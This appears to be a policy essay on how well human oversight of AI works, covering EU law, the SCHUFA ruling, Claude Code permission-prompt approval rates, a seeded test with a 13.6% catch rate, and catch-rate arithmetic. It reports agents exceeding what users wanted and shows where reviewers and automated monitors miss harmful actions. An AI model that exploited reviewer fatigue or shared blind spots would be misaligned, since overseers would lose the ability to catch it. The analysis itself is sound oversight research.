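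None of this applies yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The delay gives a standards committee time to set out how providers can comply. The law will presume that providers who follow the published standards have complied, so those standards would be a good place to say how providers should measure effective oversight.

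### Human involvement under data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation could try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends, so regulators insist that the human involvement be meaningful. Green (2021), a critique of human oversight policies, quotes two of them. The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, said a "token gesture" was not enough, and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office warned against decisions that staff have merely "rubber-stamped".

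The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked for the data behind her score. SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

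That was in effect an oversight claim, and the CJEU did not accept it as decisive. The referring German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, companies could get around Article 22 by calling the score a preparatory step. Article 22 therefore prohibits this scoring unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards.

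As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depends on the factual finding about what banks did with low scores. A lender's formal power to disregard a score was not enough. But the finding does not show that bank staff were careless, because if the scores were accurate, a bank could examine every application closely and still refuse nearly everyone with a low score. The court needed to know how far the score determined the outcome, but judging a safety claim also requires knowing whether the bank would notice a wrong score.

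### What AI companies say about user approval

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as running commands or buying things online. Their makers often cite the user's approval as a safeguard. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which describes an agent that uses websites, lists "confirmation prompts before critical actions". For a later version, OpenAI also lists a "Watch Mode", in which the user must supervise the agent on high-risk sites such as email.

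Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* includes the principle of "keeping humans in control while enabling agent autonomy". Anthropic went further in a 2026 reply to a request for information on agent security, writing that plan reviews, approval steps and tool permissions give users "meaningful control over what Claude does on their behalf".

Both companies describe approval as one protection among several, and Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* concedes that agents "act with less human oversight". But the approval step can be tested separately, as Anthropic has done for Claude Code, its coding agent.

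Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which appear before the agent runs a command. Anthropic thinks many users are "clicking through reflexively". It has since changed the default for most individual and team subscribers to an automated check that reviews the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones.

### Why 97% approval does not prove nominal review

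Most permission prompts are for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic notes, and a careful reviewer should approve those. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse only that one and have an approval rate of 99.9%, just a tenth of a percentage point lower than someone who approves everything without looking.

The same is true for any share of dangerous requests. Let p be that share, c the catch rate and f the share of safe requests that the reviewer refuses. The approval rate is then:

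1 − pc − (1 − p)f

Raising c, the share of dangerous requests that users reject, from 0 to 1 lowers the approval rate by only p, the share of requests that are dangerous. When p is small, the approval rate depends almost entirely on f, the share of safe requests that users reject, perhaps because they wanted the job done another way.

An automated reviewer can have an even higher approval rate. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a separate AI agent can review actions in place of the user, and OpenAI reports that it approves around 99% of them. Boredom cannot explain that rate, because the reviewer is a program. Among Claude Code users, the approval rate rose from 93%, reported in Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, to 97%. The rise could mean that users had become less attentive or that the agent had begun to make fewer bad requests, and the approval rate cannot show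 which.

Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work, so they clearly don't approve everything. But a plan is easier to understand than a command, users see fewer plans than commands, and they probably have opinions about how to do the job. Some of the rejections will have been matters of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors either.

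### What a seeded test found

To measure the catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the test replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no damage.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

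This is much better evidence of nominal review than the 97%, because the researchers knew that each tester had seen a command that deserved refusal. With so many testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. However, the figure may not apply to ordinary users. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. An independent replication would also be useful, because Anthropic benefits commercially if customers let its agent work longer without interruption.

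Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own settings and another AI model graded the harm.

In the earlier post, Anthropic reports that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls the check "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure" and still advises users to review important changes to live systems themselves. That advice is compatible with the seeded test, because someone reviewing one important change may be far more careful than someone answering their fiftieth prompt.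 But the test did not measure how many dangerous changes a reviewer like that would catch.

### The argument from easy checks

Leaked artifacts seem to weaken safety claims that rely on human oversight in general. Looking up a citation takes a minute or two and little expertise, and the answer is usually clear. A lawyer who signs a filing is personally liable for it, and an author has a reputation to protect. If lawyers and authors let invented citations through, they seem unlikely to do better at checking a credit score or a medical diagnosis, for which there is no database of right answers. Many overseers of AI systems also face no personal penalty for missing an error.

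The argument is strong when it concerns reviewers' ability to catch errors. Beck's participants caught most figures with wrong digits but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules. A reviewer who does not reliably confirm that a source exists cannot be relied on to notice when a real source does not support the claim.

The argument is weaker when reviewers lack motivation rather than ability. LoDuca could have opened the cases in *Mata* but didn't try. People may skip a check because it is dull and nearly always comes out fine, yet work carefully on a harder one that interests them. In the *BMJ* test of 1998, most of the referees who replied found at least one planted weakness in a paper's methods, which is much harder than looking up a reference. Claude Code users likewise seem to engage more with plans than with commands. The cases therefore don't show that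 reviewers will do worse on every harder task, but they do show that a signature is poor evidence that anyone did a check, even an easy one.

Personal liability is also a weaker incentive than it sounds. Few of the known US court cases led to a fine, and publishers have taken no action on most of the affected papers. We can therefore learn little from these cases about how people behave when they expect an error to be caught and punished.

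### How far authors and lawyers resemble AI overseers

Authors and lawyers are not trained operators. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that requires an organisation to appoint particular people, train them and give them a place in its structure. By that definition, a lawyer who signs a colleague's brief is not overseeing an AI system. Vahedy, the associate who drafted the brief in *Lacey*, did not know that AI was involved.

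This is a fair objection to using the court cases to predict what would happen in a hospital or a control room. It applies less to the approval prompts of AI agents, because the users who answer them usually aren't trained operators either. The Pakistani trial also suggests that training doesn't guarantee effective oversight.

Overseers of AI systems often have the same reasons not to look as many of the people who let chatbot text through into published work. Those people faced a deadline, trusted a colleague or expected somebody else to check later. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI output quickly, and of long periods of passive monitoring, which people do badly. A company usually buys an AI system to save time, and careful review uses up some of the time saved. The reasons people didn't look therefore explain the failures in publishing,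 but don't give much reason to expect fewer failures elsewhere.

ICLR's screening of its submissions is a better reply, because it shows that an institution can add a check that works. Anthropic's automated check suggests that something similar is possible for agents. But ICLR's software could compare each reference with existing records, while a check on an agent's actions has to judge what the user would have wanted. And if software catches most of the problems, the safety claim should rest mainly on the software's measured performance, not on the presence of a human.

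### Green's critique and the answers to it

Green made a broader case against oversight claims before ChatGPT existed, based on 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Green found that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, which creates a "false sense of security" and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

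Some of the leaked-artifact cases fit this description. The two US federal judges who withdrew rulings in 2025 both said the drafts had skipped several stages of review. Readers would have assumed that those stages worked. Courts have been less willing to excuse the people in charge than Green might fear, at least when those people are lawyers.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, before using one. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could proceed only if it was approved.

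Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a more hopeful reading of the research. They call the results mixed and cite studies in which operators did catch a system's errors. They argue that oversight can reduce risk if the overseer meets four conditions:

- causal power, meaning that the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it
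- epistemic access, meaning that the overseer knows enough about the risk and how to avert it
- self-control, which includes being able to stay attentive and carry out a decision
- fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer wants to reduce the risk

These conditions help explain why people with the same formal duty fail in different ways. A stop button would not have helped in any of the following three cases. Vahedy lacked epistemic access, because nobody had told him where the outline came from. LoDuca could easily have learned that the cases were fake, but he had no intention of checking them. A Claude Code user can refuse any command, but may no longer be paying attention after 50 prompts.

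Sterz and colleagues also describe a design that requires less of the overseer. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people choose more accurately this way than when they can pick any answer. The design lets them focus on doubtful cases, but they never see the cases in which the system's only answer is wrong.

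Gaube and colleagues offer a template for organisations to record who oversees a system and what authority, information and time those people have. When they applied it to a hiring system, they found that each of its two official overseers might leave the job to the other. The lawyers in *Lacey* had the same problem, and a completed template might have exposed it. The template describes an arrangement but does not measure how well it works. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which requires evidence from tests or actual use.

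These answers are closer to Green's position than they first appear. Walter (2023), a policy brief on the AI Act, recommends using human monitors only when someone has proved that they prevent harm "for a given case", which is similar to the first stage of Green's proposal. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do without such evidence. Green would not let an agency use the algorithm, while Article 14 lets a provider proceed if it has enabled people to oversee the system.

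Green seems right about the burden of proof, since the organisation that makes an oversight claim is best placed to test it. But democratic review can be nominal too. South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft AI policy twice without anyone noticing that some of its sources did not exist. Public approval would add little protection unless the agency published test results that outsiders could examine.

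### A worked example with ten harmful actions

Suppose an AI system attempts ten harmful actions, and a person reviews each one before it takes effect. If the review is weak, 15% is a reasonable catch rate to assume. It is close to the 13.6% in Anthropic's test and to the share of invented citations that disappear between a bioRxiv preprint and its published version, though those two figures measure very different things.

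| Who reviews the ten actions | Average number that get through |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 |
| One reviewer with a 15% catch rate | 8.5 |
| Two independent reviewers, each with a 15% catch rate | 7.2 |
| One reviewer with a 15% catch rate and one who trusts the first | 8.5 |
| One reviewer with a 90% catch rate | 1 |

An independent second reviewer catches 15% of the 8.5 actions that the first one missed, which leaves 7.2. A second reviewer who trusts the first approves everything the first let through, so all 8.5 remain. Every arrangement except the first has a human in the loop, so an oversight claim based only on that fact would fit the other four equally well.

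Adding weak reviewers makes a system safer only slowly. It would take about 14 independent reviewers who each catch 15% of harmful actions to match one who catches 90%. Even the better reviewer may not be good enough if a single failure would be a disaster. If a system attempts ten harmful actions, the chance that this reviewer catches them all is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so at least one gets through about 65% of the time.

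The example also gives a rough measure of the false sense of security that Green describes. A reviewer with a 15% catch rate is better than no reviewer if nothing else changes. But the company may give the system riskier work because a human is watching. If the number of harmful actions rises from 10 to 12, then 10.2 get through on average, slightly more than with no reviewer and the original workload. An increase of about 18% in harmful actions cancels the reviewer's benefit.

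Even reviewers who never communicate are rarely fully independent, because they tend to miss the same things. In Anthropic's test, the automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The human testers refused only 6 of those 116, but would have refused about 16 if they had caught them at their usual rate. At these rates, out of ten harmful actions, the automated check alone would let through an average of 1.10, and adding the human would reduce this only to 1.04. The improvement could be even smaller if the human knew that software had already approved the command.

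### What an oversight claim should report

The most important figure is the catch rate on a seeded test, because without it nobody can tell which row of the table applies. The planted errors should resemble the ones the system makes, and reviewers should encounter them during normal work, including late in a long session. The claim should give separate rates for different kinds of error, since an average could hide a result like the 31% in Beck's experiment. It should also state how often reviewers refused harmless items, because a reviewer could get a perfect catch rate by refusing everything.

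The number of planted errors also affects how precisely the catch rate can be measured. If reviewers catch 18 of 20, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. In the worked example, three harmful actions would get through at the low end of that range and fewer than one at the high end.

Time per item is easier to measure, because most software can record when an item appeared and when the reviewer answered. It is most useful for ruling out substantive review. If reading a request properly takes 30 seconds and the typical approval takes two, most of the approvals were nominal. Longer times are weaker evidence that review works, because people can study an item carefully and still miss the error. A safety claim should therefore include how long reviewers take, how long a careful check needs, and how many items each person handles in a day. Anthropic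 says permission prompts can require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions daily. At 30 seconds each, 200 prompts would take an hour and forty minutes.

A reviewer with the formal power to refuse may have little chance to use it. The local counsel in Delaware could have declined to file the brief, but he received it at the last minute. A useful safety claim would include who can overrule a refusal, whether refusing makes extra work for the reviewer, and how many refusals stood. It should also include the share of actions that reach a reviewer, because a catch rate covers only those actions. In Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off.

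Anyone whose safety claim relies on more than one reviewer should say whether the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict. The best evidence that the reviewers are independent is the number of planted errors that the first missed and the second caught. Without this number, readers can't tell whether two reviewers in the worked example would let through 7.2 harmful actions or 8.5.

Existing rules and published figures cover only some of this:

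| | Article 14 of the AI Act | Anthropic's figures for Claude Code prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on a seeded test | No figure required | 13.6% |
| Time per item | No figure required | Not reported |
| Power to refuse | Required | Users can refuse any prompt, and refuse 3% |
| Independence of reviewers | Required for remote biometric identification, with exceptions | One human reviewer, whose misses overlap with those of the automated check |

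A hospital or a bank could report all four in a short paragraph. It might state that reviewers caught 72 of 80 planted errors and refused 2% of harmless items, that they typically spent 40 seconds on a check that needs 30, and that no manager could overrule them. If second reviewers, who had not seen the first verdict, caught four of the eight errors the first reviewers missed, the two layers together would catch 95%. The test takes some staff time and has to be repeated when the system or the workload changes. ICML and Anthropic have already run seeded tests on thousands of reviews and more than a thousand testers, so the method is practical for organisations that want to make the claim.
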